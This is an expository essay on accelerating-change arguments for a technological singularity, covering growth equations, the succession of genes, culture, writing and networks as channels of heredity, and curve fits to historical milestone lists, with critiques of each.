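# Accelerating-change arguments for a technological singularity: genes, culture, writing, networks and the growth of knowledge

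## What the argument claims and which growth curves it needs

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for unaided humans to follow or predict. Some people who expect one argue from history that change has been speeding up since life began, first in biology and then in human technology, and that it will outrun human understanding if the trend continues. Most versions of the argument expect this to happen in the twenty-first century.

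The evolutionary form of the argument starts from channels of heredity, the ways in which living things store what they have learned and pass it on, of which proponents usually list four. Genes came first. Organisms varied at random, the better adapted left more descendants, and useful changes spread over many generations. Culture, meaning imitation and speech, let one animal learn a trick from another within a lifetime. Writing and print preserved what people knew after their deaths and carried it to strangers. Digital networks now do the same in seconds. Each channel works faster than the one before, and proponents project the sequence forward to a successor, usually machine intelligence, that would gain knowledge too quickly for humans to take part. They put genes and science in one series because they accept evolutionary epistemology, the view that knowledge grows by variation, selection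 and retention, as biological adaptation does.

One version of the argument, *The Rapid Evolution of Knowledge*, gives figures for how long an idea needs to spread around the world under each form of memory: 100 million years for the first chemical replicators, 1,000 years for spoken language, ten years for writing, one year for print and eight hours for the internet. The figures are very round, and a self-copying molecule spreads an "idea" only in a loose sense. Still, the time falls about a millionfold from language to the internet, and the downward trend is not in doubt.

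Suppose the figures are right. Whether a singularity follows depends on what the word means and on the shape of the curve.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is, in the simplest case, a point where a quantity goes to infinity. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil gives the example of 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. If a formula for growth behaves like this at some date, that date is a finite-time singularity. People also use the word for a limit to prediction, and for the arrival of superhuman minds. The predictive sense resembles an older idea. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* recounts that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote of "singular points", such as a watershed, where an imperceptible push decides which valley a thing falls into and prediction becomes impossible.

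The use of "singularity" to describe human history goes back to an obituary by Stanislaw Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. He described the conversation in one sentence, gave no date for it, and did not present the words as von Neumann's own. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) said that he had written the first draft in haste to meet a deadline. Later writers have read too much into the sentence. Kurzweil prints it as a quotation from von Neumann and takes it to mean that progress is exponential, although Ulam mentions no growth law.

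The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used the term in *Omni* magazine in 1983 and gave it its best-known form ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. For Vinge (1993), the essential event is the creation of intelligence greater than human, which he expected between 2005 and 2030. He thought von Neumann had still been thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge argued that the arrival of superhuman minds limits prediction because it is "a point where our models must be discarded". His favourite comparison is with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would bring another such increase in speed. This is close to the argument from channels, except that the series ends with a mind instead of a medium.

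Neither Vinge nor Kurzweil expects an actual infinity. In slides for a talk, Vinge (2005) explained that he had borrowed the word "singularity" by analogy from mathematics, where it means a place where some regularity breaks down, and from physics, where it means a place where the rules change. He added that nothing need become infinite there. Kurzweil writes that growth rates will stay finite but will be so high that history will appear to rupture.

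Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), counted nine meanings of the term in the literature. One is infinite progress, which he found few people, if any, think plausible. He also complained that the word "singularity" leads people to assume an infinity and then dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), objected that the bolder claims made under the name contradict each other. Anyone who extends today's curve for computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, assumes both that the world after their arrival is predictable and that smarter designers would not bend the curve upwards.

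The three meanings also differ in how much acceleration they require. The arrival of superhuman minds requires none. In one model that Sandberg sketches, machine ability rises linearly while human ability stays constant, so machines eventually overtake humans. A limit to prediction requires only that change be fast relative to how quickly people can follow it. An infinity requires more, because most growth curves never produce one.

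### The growth equation

Let K stand for the stock of knowledge and t for time in years. A common way to model its growth is

dK/dt = c·K^φ

The left side is the knowledge gained per year, and c is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent φ (phi), the returns parameter, measures how strongly existing knowledge affects that gain. Existing knowledge has no effect when φ = 0, raises the gain when φ is positive, and lowers it when φ is negative, perhaps because the easy discoveries have already been made.

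Take a stock that starts at 1 and starts out growing 1% a year, so that c = 0.01.

- With φ = 0 the stock gains 0.01 every year and doubles in 100 years.
- With φ = 1 the gain is always 1% of the current stock. This is exponential growth. The stock doubles every 69 years and stands at 2.7 after 100.
- With φ = 2 the percentage rate rises with the stock: 1% a year when K is 1, 2% when K is 2, 10% when K is 10. This is hyperbolic growth, and the solution is K = 1/(1 − t/100). The first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25, the next 12.5. Since 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … adds up to 100, infinitely many doublings fit in before year 100, and there the formula gives infinity.

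| Year | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 90 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 99 | 1.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 100 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

For the first twenty years the four stocks stay within about 5% of one another, so a historian with slightly noisy records could not tell which curve the world was following. By year 90 the hyperbola is easy to distinguish from the other curves.

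Every φ above 1 gives a finite-time singularity, but the date depends heavily on φ. It falls 1/((φ − 1)·g) years from the start, where g is the starting growth rate. If g is 1% a year, the singularity comes in year 100 for φ = 2, year 200 for φ = 1.5 and year 1,000 for φ = 1.1. A forecaster who wants a date therefore has to know φ fairly exactly, not just that it exceeds 1. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, call such a singularity "movable" because its date depends on the initial condition. They also describe cases in which the stock itself stays finite at the critical date and only its growth rate becomes infinite.

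Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows this with a test that works for any growth law. If f(K) is the yearly gain when the stock is K, adding one more unit takes roughly 1/f(K) years. There is a finite-time singularity if these waiting times, added up as K goes to infinity, have a finite total. The total is finite when φ = 2, because the waits shrink like 1/K², but it grows without limit when φ = 1, because they shrink only like 1/K.

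The growth law f(K) = c·K·log K lies between the two. Its percentage growth rate rises forever and the stock eventually overtakes every exponential, but the waiting times still add up to infinity, so the stock stays finite at every date. The result is double exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil reports this kind of growth in the price-performance of computers. If he is right about the data, the curve still has no finite-time singularity. Ord argues that K·log K seems like a freak case, squeezed between φ = 1 and φ = 1.0001, only if one has already assumed that the law must be a power of K.

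Some theorists go further and rule out φ > 1 altogether because of the infinity. Sandberg reports a paper that sets two conditions. Knowledge must not become infinite at a finite date in the future, and it must not start from nothing at a finite date in the past. Any φ above 1 breaks the first condition, and any φ below 1 breaks the second (the straight line in the example above hits zero a hundred years before the start), so only exponential growth, with φ = 1, meets both. Sandberg objects that the model need not hold for all time, which I think is true of any simple model.

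Ord also argues that a hyperbola can fit a long stretch of growth very well and then stop fitting because of a factor the model left out.

### The logistic curve

Exponentials usually give way too, because growth runs into a ceiling. The standard equation for this is the logistic,

dK/dt = c·K·(1 − K/M)

where M is the ceiling. While K is a tiny fraction of M, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and the growth is exponential for all practical purposes. The yearly gain peaks when K reaches half of M, and after that it dwindles towards nothing, which gives the curve its S shape.

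With a ceiling of 1,000 times the starting stock and c still at 0.01, the logistic stock after 100 years is 2.71 times its starting size and the exponential one 2.72. After 300 years they are 19.7 and 20.1, a gap of 2%. The difference becomes hard to miss only around year 500 (129 against 148), and the logistic stock reaches half its ceiling in year 691. Raising the ceiling to a million times the starting stock moves that halfway point to year 1,382 but hardly changes the first 300 years. Early data are therefore almost no help in working out where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

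Sandberg thinks a ceiling is less obvious for knowledge than for things that consume land or fuel. Physics limits how much information a region of space can hold, but the limit is very high, on the order of 10^43 bits for an object of one kilogram and one metre. The ceiling might be lower if nature contains a limited number of useful facts, which get harder to find as fewer remain. In that case the "singularity" could be just the halfway point to the ceiling, when change is fastest.

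### Acceleration without a date

The premise that change is speeding up is weak because it also holds for growth curves with no finite-time singularity. These include exponential growth, the first half of a logistic curve, and growth with φ = 0.5, where each year adds more knowledge than the year before even though the percentage growth rate keeps falling. In fact, the premise holds for every φ above zero.

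Most popular accounts assume exponential growth. In the example, each 69-year stretch of the curve has the same shape as the one before it, at twice the scale. The "knee of the curve", after which Kurzweil says growth turns explosive, therefore depends on how the graph is drawn, and compressing the vertical axis moves it to a later year. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Andrey Korotayev (2018) objects that Kurzweil calls the acceleration exponential, although an exponential has no singularity and the milestones in Kurzweil's own charts fit a hyperbola.

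An exponential can still yield a forecast if the forecaster supplies a threshold. Kurzweil estimates the computing power of the human brain and projects the year in which machines will reach it. That date depends only on the brain estimate and the recent trend in computing, so someone who rejected the argument's long history of genes, culture and writing could arrive at the same year.

### What to count as knowledge

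K has no agreed unit, so people who want to fit a curve have to use a stand-in for it.

Kurzweil and others track the growth of knowledge by listing turning points in life and technology and measuring the gaps between them. This gives a rate of change rather than a total amount of knowledge, and the result depends on which turning points they choose. Others use world population or economic output, on the theory that better technology feeds more people and produces more goods, but wars, birth control and much else also affect those totals. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (Heylighen, 2007) finds that the speed of information transmission has grown much faster than exponentially over the past two centuries, though a fast channel may carry very little that is new. Counting stored bits has a similar problem, since a thousand copies of a file take up a thousand times the space of one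 but contain no extra discovery.

Publications and patents come closer to counting individual discoveries, but even a single series can give conflicting answers. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (2014) fits growth laws to United States patent records. Growth appears exponential during the Industrial Revolution (φ = 1) and slower in the next period, which includes two world wars and the Great Depression (φ < 1). Only the years after 1980 fit a hyperbola (φ > 1). The paper adds that economic conditions and the workings of the patent office influence some of the rapid changes, so part of the change in φ may have nothing to do with knowledge.

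The value of φ depends on the choice of unit, so better data would not remove the difficulty. In one of his 2005 slides, Vinge imagined the singularity failing because the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. If hardware power doubled every two years, software would then improve by a fixed amount every two years. Measuring progress in hardware would give φ = 1, while measuring it in software would give φ = 0.

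Changing the measure can also turn a hyperbola into a straight line. Suppose that K records how many times rarer people's errors have become since some starting date, and that it follows the φ = 2 curve from the example, reaching infinity in year 100. The share of the original errors that people have eliminated is 1 − 1/K, which equals t/100. By this measure of the same history, people remove one per cent of the original errors every year until none are left in year 100.

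## The case from successive channels of heredity

Even without a unit for knowledge, one can ask how long a significant change takes. William P. Hall, a Melbourne evolutionary biologist who spent much of his career in industrial knowledge management, took this approach in a 2014 talk, the fullest statement of the argument from channels. He argued that a significant change took millions of years when genes were the only channel. In his account, culture cut that time to millennia, writing and print cut it to centuries and then decades, and the internet has cut it to years or months.

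The table sets Hall's timescales beside the usual estimates of when each channel began.

| Channel | Began | Time for a significant change (Hall) |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 3.5 to 3.8 billion years ago | geological ages |
| Culture | at least 3.3 million years ago (oldest known stone tools) | millions of years, later millennia |
| Writing and print | about 5,000 years ago (writing); about 1450 (Gutenberg's press) | centuries, later decades |
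| Digital networks | 1969 (ARPANET); 1991 (public web) | years or months |

A new channel operates alongside the older ones. People still inherit genes, and children still learn by watching and listening, so the last column gives the pace of the fastest channel available at the time.

The row for culture covers rates of change ranging from one significant change in millions of years to one in millennia. Toolmakers copied one another throughout, so imitation alone cannot explain the speed-up. The arrival of speech may explain some of it. The rest may be due to a larger stock of techniques to build on, or more people building on them, neither of which is a change in the channel of heredity.

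### Knowledge by trial and error

Hall puts genes and libraries in one series because he follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that all living things gain knowledge by solving problems. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), Popper summed up the process in a schema:

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

P₁ stands for a problem, TT for tentative theories (or tentative solutions), EE for the elimination of errors, and P₂ for the new problem that the surviving solution leaves behind. Nobody has to be aware of the problem. Suppose a poisonous plant grows where some animals feed. Their offspring differ slightly in what they will eat, and the ones that eat the plant die. The survivors also avoid some harmless plants that taste similar, so their new problem is that they go hungry more often.

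Popper thought a scientist with a faulty theory goes through the same stages, and the growth of knowledge follows this pattern from the amoeba to Einstein. The main difference is that an amoeba's mistaken "theory" is part of its body, so the mistake kills the amoeba, whereas Einstein could write his theory down, look for its faults, drop it if it failed and live to try another. Popper gave the cycle no fixed length, so one turn might take a generation or an afternoon. Hall argues that the turns have been getting shorter.

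Popper also divided what exists into three worlds. World 1 contains physical things. World 2 contains mental states, such as experiences and beliefs. World 3 contains the contents of thoughts, such as theories, problems and arguments. A printed copy of Euclid's Elements belongs to World 1, and a reader's understanding of it belongs to World 2. The theorems belong to World 3, along with any consequences that nobody has noticed yet.

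To show that World 3 matters, Popper imagined two disasters. The first destroys all machines and tools, and everyone's memory of how to use them, but spares the libraries and people's ability to learn from books. After much suffering, civilisation might get going again. The second destroys the libraries as well, and civilisation would not return for many millennia. This is why Hall gives writing a channel of its own. Once a theory exists outside its author's head, strangers can criticise it, it can fail without killing anyone, and it can survive after the author dies.

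The psychologist Donald Campbell coined the term "evolutionary epistemology", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*. He described the growth of knowledge as blind variation and selective retention. Variations are "blind" in Campbell's sense if they arise without advance knowledge of which will work, and they need not be random or equally likely.

Blind trial is slow and wasteful, and much of Campbell's work explains how living things get around it by using an inner test in place of one that could kill them. An animal that sees a cliff can avoid it without first falling off, and an animal that tastes something bitter can spit it out before the poison does much harm. In a 1974 essay, Campbell arranged these substitutes in a rough hierarchy of ten levels. The lowest are blind movement without memory and senses that explore at a distance. Habit and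 instinct come next, then thought about what is in view and thought that relies on memory. The upper levels are social: learning by watching others, language, the accumulation of culture, and science.

Campbell made two claims about all such short cuts. First, each one embodies knowledge gained through earlier blind trials, as the ability to taste bitterness reflects the deaths of animals that lacked it. Second, each one contains its own process of trial and error, which takes less time and effort, as when a chess player rejects a dozen bad moves without touching a piece. Together, these claims explain how knowledge can speed up the gaining of knowledge, since a good test is a product of past learning and makes further learning easier. However, the inner test may not match what it replaces, as when saccharin tastes sweet but provides no nourishment.

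### Why Hall ties knowledge to life

Popper and Campbell took it for granted that living things have problems. Hall wanted to know what it means to be alive, what knowledge is, and how the two are related. He found his answer in autopoiesis ("self-production"), a definition of life by the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. Hall (2011), in *Physical Basis for the Emergence of Autopoiesis, Cognition and Knowledge*, traces the definition to 1960, when a medical student asked Maturana exactly what had begun 3.8 billion years ago that lets us say life began then, and Maturana could not answer.

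One list of the properties of life has ten items, including metabolism, growth, reproduction and response to stimuli. Hall objects that some of the ten are neither necessary nor sufficient for life. Maturana and Varela instead proposed a single condition, that a living thing be an autopoietic system, meaning a network of processes that produces its own components. The components interact to keep the network running and form the boundary that separates it from its surroundings. A cell meets the condition because its enzymes help to build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart. A candle flame does not meet it, because it keeps itself alight but builds no boundary. Matter and energy still pass through an autopoietic system, which is "closed" only in the sense that its own processes determine how it responds to outside events.

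Hall concludes from this that life and the construction of knowledge are inseparable. The argument is roughly that a cell lasts only while its processes keep rebuilding one another. Heat, drought or poison can interrupt them, so the cell has problems in Popper's sense even though it has no mind. Cells whose structure happens to cope survive and divide, and their descendants inherit that structure. It is a solution that has survived testing, which makes it knowledge on Popper's account. If this is right, knowledge is as old as life, and the two have evolved together ever since.

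Hall adds that observing and acting are physical processes, so an organism always acts a little after it observes. In his words, "The worlds living systems act on are not those observed." A shorter delay leaves less time for the world to change before the organism acts. The same idea has a long history in military theory. *Biological nature of knowledge in the learning organisation* (Hall, 2005), which treats large organisations as autopoietic systems that learn and evolve, draws on a version by the American strategist John Boyd. Boyd held that the side that observes, decides and acts faster than its opponent tends to win.

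Maturana came to reject that extension. In 2002 he argued that only molecules, jostled by heat, spontaneously assemble into more molecules of the same kind without outside support, and that autopoiesis therefore exists only at the molecular level. Hall thinks many critics who reached similar conclusions had misunderstood the original proposal, but he concedes that mainstream biology has virtually ignored the whole idea.

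The argument for a singularity does not depend on who is right about this. If Maturana is right, a company or a city is not alive, but its library still stores what people have learned. Autopoiesis supports the claim that genes carry knowledge and explains why knowledge and life would have started together, but it gives no reason to expect acceleration.

### One poisonous plant in four channels

Hemlock looks much like wild carrot and grows in some of the same places. Suppose a population of foragers, first animals and later people, has to learn to avoid hemlock.

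With genes as the only channel, the population improves when some animals are born with a distaste for hemlock and leave more offspring than the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard equation for selection of this kind:

p′ = p·w/w̄

Here p is the share of the population with the trait, w is the fitness of the animals that have it, w̄ is the average fitness, and p′ is the share in the next generation. If the distaste raises the number of surviving offspring by 1%, the ratio of animals with the trait to animals without it grows by 1% a generation (ignoring the complications of sexual reproduction). The trait then takes 694 generations to spread from one animal in a thousand to one in two, or about 17,000 years for a species that breeds at the age of 25. Stronger selection works faster, but more animals die. If hemlock killed half of the animals without the distaste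 before they could breed, the same spread would take ten generations, or 250 years.

Selection can therefore deal with hemlock if hemlock stays put for thousands of years. In *Darwin Machines and the Nature of Knowledge* (1994), the psychologist Henry Plotkin explained why selection fails with quicker changes. An animal's genes are fixed at conception. If hemlock spreads into the valley a year later, selection can make a difference only through the next generation, so genes cannot track a change that comes and goes within a generation. Plotkin argued that this is why some animals evolved brains that can learn within a lifetime, and why culture, which passes on what individuals learn, could also be useful.

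A faster system of adaptation helps only when conditions change at an intermediate rate. Genes can adapt a species to a danger that lasts for many generations, without the extra energy a large brain uses. If plants switched between poisonous and harmless from one meal to the next, learning which ones to avoid would be useless. Plotkin's argument explains why fast learning evolved, but it does not imply an endless series of faster systems. Such a series would require the things people need to learn about to keep changing faster too. They might, because much of what people now adapt to is other people's inventions.

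Learning by a single animal is a step between genes and culture. In 1966 the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water while lights flashed and a clicker sounded. They then made some of the rats ill and gave others electric shocks. The rats that had been ill later avoided the flavour but not the lights and noise, and the shocked rats did the reverse. The rats learned within days what selection would have needed many generations to build in, but selection had already narrowed down the causes that a rat connects with illness, as one would expect from Campbell's account of short cuts.

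An inner test also has to be fairly reliable before it beats a fixed habit. Suppose that one plant in ten is hemlock, that eating a carrot is worth 1 to the animal and that eating hemlock costs it 50. The safest fixed habit is to leave both plants alone. According to a formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, tasting each plant first does better than this only if

Pr(eat | carrot) / Pr(eat | hemlock) > (0.1 × 50) / (0.9 × 1) ≈ 5.6

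An animal that correctly identifies each plant by taste 80% of the time has a ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4, and would do better to leave both plants alone. At 90%, the ratio is 9 and tasting is worthwhile. The formula leaves out the resources that tasting requires, so a sense organ or brain that uses a lot of them would have to be even more accurate.

What the animal learns dies with it unless another animal can copy it. With culture, a whole band can learn from one poisoning. A child who sees her mother pass over the plant can learn to avoid it without eating it, and her mother can tell her details she might not notice by watching, such as that hemlock has a smooth stem with purple blotches, while a wild carrot's is hairy. The equation for selection still applies, but an idea's fitness depends on how likely people are to pass it on or reject it, and a round of teaching replaces a generation. If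 the ratio of people who know the rule to people who don't doubles every month, the rule goes from one person in a thousand to one in two in ten rounds, which matches the number of generations under the harshest genetic selection above. But the rule can spread without further deaths, and ten rounds take ten months instead of 250 years.

Speech has weaknesses too. Details change in the retelling, and a small band can lose the rule if the few people who know it die. A written herbal addresses both problems. It reaches readers who have never met anyone poisoned by hemlock, including readers born centuries later, and they can compare two accounts to see where they differ. Copying by hand still introduced errors, especially in pictures. Pliny the Elder complained in the first century that copyists spoiled the plant illustrations in herbals. With print, every copy of an edition has the same woodcut,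 and a botanist who spots a mistake can get it corrected throughout the next edition.

A walker can photograph the plant, send the picture to an expert over a digital network and get an answer within minutes. The network copies the picture exactly and at almost no cost. But it does not make hemlock act any faster, and someone must still have discovered that the plant is poisonous. Faster sharing shortens the cycle only to the extent that slow sharing was delaying it.

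The next table compares the channels on the factors that set the length of the cycle and how much of the result survives it.

| | Genes | Culture | Writing and print | Digital networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a failed trial | often a death | an illness or a death, but one can teach many | often just a failed experiment or argument | the same, or a failed simulation |
| Time per trial | a generation | minutes to years | minutes to years | seconds (in simulation) to years |
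| Who can inherit the result | descendants (in bacteria, sometimes neighbours) | anyone within sight or earshot | any reader, now or later | anyone connected |
| Fidelity of copying | very high | low to moderate | moderate by hand, high in print | practically exact |
| Storage | the genome | living memories | books and archives | computer memory, cheap and searchable |

The factors do not all improve together. Fidelity falls sharply from genes to speech, but culture still outperforms genes because its trials are short and anyone nearby can inherit the results. Writing and print then recover much of the lost fidelity. The move from genes to brains and culture shortens trials the most, while writing and networks mostly improve how people store and pass on the results.

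### The five premises

In its strongest form, the argument from channels to a singularity has five premises.

1. Biological adaptation and science are both knowledge, and they grow by the same process of trial and error.
2. Each channel of heredity gains knowledge faster than the one before.
3. The gains are kept, so that later learners build on them.
4. Knowledge speeds the gaining of more knowledge.
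5. The pattern continues beyond the limits of human beings.

The series can include genes only if adaptation and science both count as knowledge. Without genes, which cover more than 99% of its length in years, it would be an argument about human history alone. Selection may well have shaped the brain even if scientific theories do not grow by selection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that these two forms of evolutionary epistemology "do not stand or fall together".

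The argument assumes that gains are kept, and growth depends heavily on this premise. If discovery adds 1% a year to the stock of knowledge while death, fire and forgetting remove 1%, the stock does not grow. Better storage could then start growth even if the rate of discovery stayed the same. The premise is one of the stronger parts of the argument, because print and digital copies make it much harder to lose something that people care about. They help less with practical skills that nobody has managed to write down.

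In the growth equation dK/dt = c·K^φ, K is the stock of knowledge, c is larger for faster channels, and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge affects the growth of new knowledge. When φ is 1, a larger c alone does not produce a finite-time singularity. But a series of channels can produce one even if φ is 1 within each channel.

Suppose that knowledge grows exponentially in every channel, at 1% a year in the first, 10% in the second, 100% in the third and so on, and that a new channel opens whenever the stock of knowledge has grown a hundredfold. The first channel then lasts 461 years, the second 46 and the third 4.6. The total stays below 512 years however many channels there are, so infinitely many would open within that time. Across the series, the growth rate rises tenfold each time the stock rises a hundredfold, as it would with φ = 1.5.

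This is probably the best case for reading Hall's timescales as a run-up to a singularity, and it shows how much the conclusion depends on the pattern continuing. If the third channel were the last, knowledge would keep growing at 100% a year, which is very fast but still ordinary exponential growth. Reaching infinity would require an endless series of new channels, each opening on schedule, and the historical record contains four.

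The looser meanings of "singularity" require only one more channel. If that channel were a machine that learned much faster than people, superhuman minds would exist and human forecasts might well fail, even if no other channel followed.

There is also reason to think one more channel could make a large difference, because culture, writing and networks all depend on human brains. People read at a limited speed, need decades of training to reach the frontier of a science, and live only so long. A chemist can get a million papers through a network but will read only a few hundred. A learner without those limits could use far more of what the existing channels store. It might also replace some slow physical trials with simulations, which are inner tests in Campbell's sense. Like a sense of taste, a simulation is only as good as its match with the world, and somebody has to check that match by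 experiment.

Hall reaches his conclusion reluctantly, and he leaves open whether the acceleration will be a singularity, a spike or an S-curve. A "spike" usually means a climb so steep that people cannot see past it, though it need not reach infinity. An S-curve would be logistic growth, with the present somewhere on the steep part. A list of past timescales cannot show which of these will occur.

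By May 2015, Hall was also looking for a solution. Describing a talk to the Philosophy Forum in *bill.hall's blog*, Hall says that the exponential growth of knowledge is creating a singularity and may also offer "some way to avoid or manage the singularity crisis". Since the growth is exponential, the crisis must be that change outruns people's ability to cope. Whether more knowledge would relieve it depends on which kind of knowledge grows fastest. A society that learns to build powerful machines in five years but takes fifty to learn to govern them still has a crisis.

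## The case from dated milestones, and whether the lists show acceleration

Hall's series has only four entries. Other writers have listed twenty or thirty turning points, from the formation of the galaxy or the origin of life to the internet, and fitted formulas to the gaps between them. The gaps shrink towards the present, and some of the formulas reach infinity in the late 2020s. That would be good evidence of an approaching singularity if the gaps shrink because history sped up, but they might also shrink because of how people choose what to list.

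### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The best-known version of the argument is Kurzweil's, in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*. He holds that evolution speeds up because each stage uses the products of the stage before. DNA kept a protected record of designs that worked, so later experiments could start from them. Once animal body plans had evolved in the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago, later evolution could mainly change organs such as the brain. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but now they use computers to design new ones. Investment adds a second feedback loop, because people put more money into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Progress in any one technology eventually levels off, but Kurzweil expects another to take over.

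Kurzweil describes the growth of "order", which he defines as information that fits a purpose. A longer recording of radiation from space contains more information but no more order, while a theory that unifies two older ones can increase order with fewer words. Order, like knowledge, has no unit, so he measures its growth by the time between major turning points, or "paradigm shifts".

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil divides history into six epochs by where information is stored: in atoms and molecules, in DNA, in brains, in human technology, in a merger of technology with human intelligence, and finally in matter throughout the universe. The last two are still to come. His scheme starts earlier than Hall's and puts writing and computers in one epoch, whereas Hall treats them as two channels.

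The evidence is a set of charts. One combines fifteen lists of key events from sources such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Each point shows an event's age on one axis and the time until the next event on the other, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall roughly along a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

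Kurzweil says the pace of progress now doubles every decade, and from this he claims that the twenty-first century will bring about 200 centuries of progress at the pace of its first years. The sum works if each decade counts at the pace it reaches by its end, because 20 + 40 + 80 + … + 10,240 comes to about 20,000 years. The same method gives the whole twentieth century only about 20 years of progress at the same early-2000s pace. This growth is exponential, or double exponential if the doubling time is also shrinking, as Kurzweil says, and neither kind has a finite-time singularity.

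Kurzweil based his date for the singularity, 2045, on the falling cost of computing, not on the milestones. He projected that trend to a year when the machine intelligence built that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He kept the date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), along with his older forecast that machines will match human intelligence by 2029.

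### How a list of milestones gives a date

A list of milestones implies a date for the singularity if the intervals between them shrink by a constant factor. Suppose each interval is half as long as the one before and the latest was 16 years. The remaining intervals are 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on, which add up to 16 years. Infinitely many milestones would fall within that time, and the series could not continue beyond it. In general, if each interval is shorter than the one before by a factor of α, the time remaining is the latest interval divided by α − 1. A factor of 3 leaves half the latest interval, and a factor of 1.5 leaves twice as long as that interval.

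*Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, an online appendix to a book, applies the halving rule to Kurzweil's own figures. He had said that people would repeat the progress of the twentieth century in 14 years from 2000, and then again in 7. If the halving continues, the fifteenth repetition takes about eight hours, and the whole series is over by 2028. The appendix treats this absurd result as a refutation, but Kurzweil's law does not imply endless halving. If the pace of progress doubles every decade, successive blocks of twenty years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The first two are close to his 14 and 7, but the later ones shrink more and more slowly, and their sum grows without limit.

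Some published dates don't come from a list either. Francis Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* forecasts a singularity "around 2040", a date that summarizes four estimates by other people: 2005 to 2030 from Vinge, 2026 from an old extrapolation of world population, 2045 from Kurzweil, and 2052 (give or take ten years) from Johansen and Sornette's curves for population and finance. Since these estimates extrapolate different things, their rough agreement is weak support for any one date. Heylighen himself puts little weight on the date and cares more about the change he thinks it marks, in which people and computers become so closely linked that they work as a "global brain".

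Most of the later work relies on a list that the physicist Theodore Modis published in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002). He collected thirteen sets of turning points, with 302 dates in total, and most of Kurzweil's fifteen lists are among them. Modis drew up the thirteenth set himself, partly because Sagan's was the only one of the other twelve that covered the twentieth century. He then grouped the dates into 28 clusters, which he called canonical milestones. The first is the Big Bang, and the last, dated 1995, is the internet together with the sequencing of the human genome.

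Nobody can directly measure how much complexity a milestone adds, so Modis defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all 28 are equally important. The complexity added is then one divided by the gap. He fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to these values. On the exponential, each gap is shorter than the last by a factor of 2.13, so the next three gaps would be 13.4, 6.3 and 3.0 years and every future milestone would arrive within 26 years of 2000. On the logistic, the rate of change peaked around 1990 and the next gaps would be 38, 45 and 69 years. Modis chose the logistic because it fitted somewhat better and because the exponential would fit all future change into the lifetime of people already middle-aged. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that his data could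 show either the first half of an S-curve or a run-up to a singularity.

Calling Modis's curve "exponential" can be confusing because its horizontal axis counts milestones, not years. The rate rises by a fixed factor from one milestone to the next, and the milestones get closer together in time, so the same curve plotted against calendar years is a hyperbola.

Korotayev plotted it that way. He took 27 of the milestones, leaving out the Big Bang as Kurzweil had, and defined the rate of change y as one divided by the time to the next milestone. The best-fitting curve was

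y = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where t is the year. It has an R² of 0.9989, which means that it accounts for 99.89% of the variation in the data. He then did the same with a list of twenty "biospheric revolutions" by the Moscow physicist Alexander Panov, which starts with the origin of life and ends with the information revolution of 1950. There the best fit was

y = 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01

with an R² of 0.9991. With y in place of K in the growth equation dK/dt = c·K^φ, both curves are very close to the case φ = 2.

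If y = 2/(2029 − t), the gap to the next milestone is always half the time left until 2029. Around 1829 the typical gap would be a century, and around the year 29 it would be a thousand years.

Korotayev does not expect infinite change, or even a burst of change, in 2029, when his curve goes to infinity. World population followed a hyperbola with almost the same end date until the early 1970s, but then its growth slowed, decades before that date. He thinks technological change has begun to slow too, and he reads the date as a sign of a turning point after which change becomes slower over the long term. A fitted curve cannot confirm this, because a hyperbola has no turning point, so the support has to come from evidence outside the list, such as the slowdown in population growth.

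### Why a list may converge on the day someone draws it up

Hall dates his four channels to about 4 billion, 5 million, 5,000 and 50 years before his talk. Each channel is 100 to 1,000 times as old as the next, so they are fairly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of age. The average ratio is about 430. If the series continued at that ratio, a fifth channel would have opened six weeks before the talk and a sixth about two hours before it.

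Entries spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale always cluster just before the date the compiler counts back from, because an age can be divided by 430, or by 2, indefinitely without reaching zero. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made this objection to Kurzweil's chart in 2006. He argued that such a chart would put the singularity in the present whenever anyone drew it.

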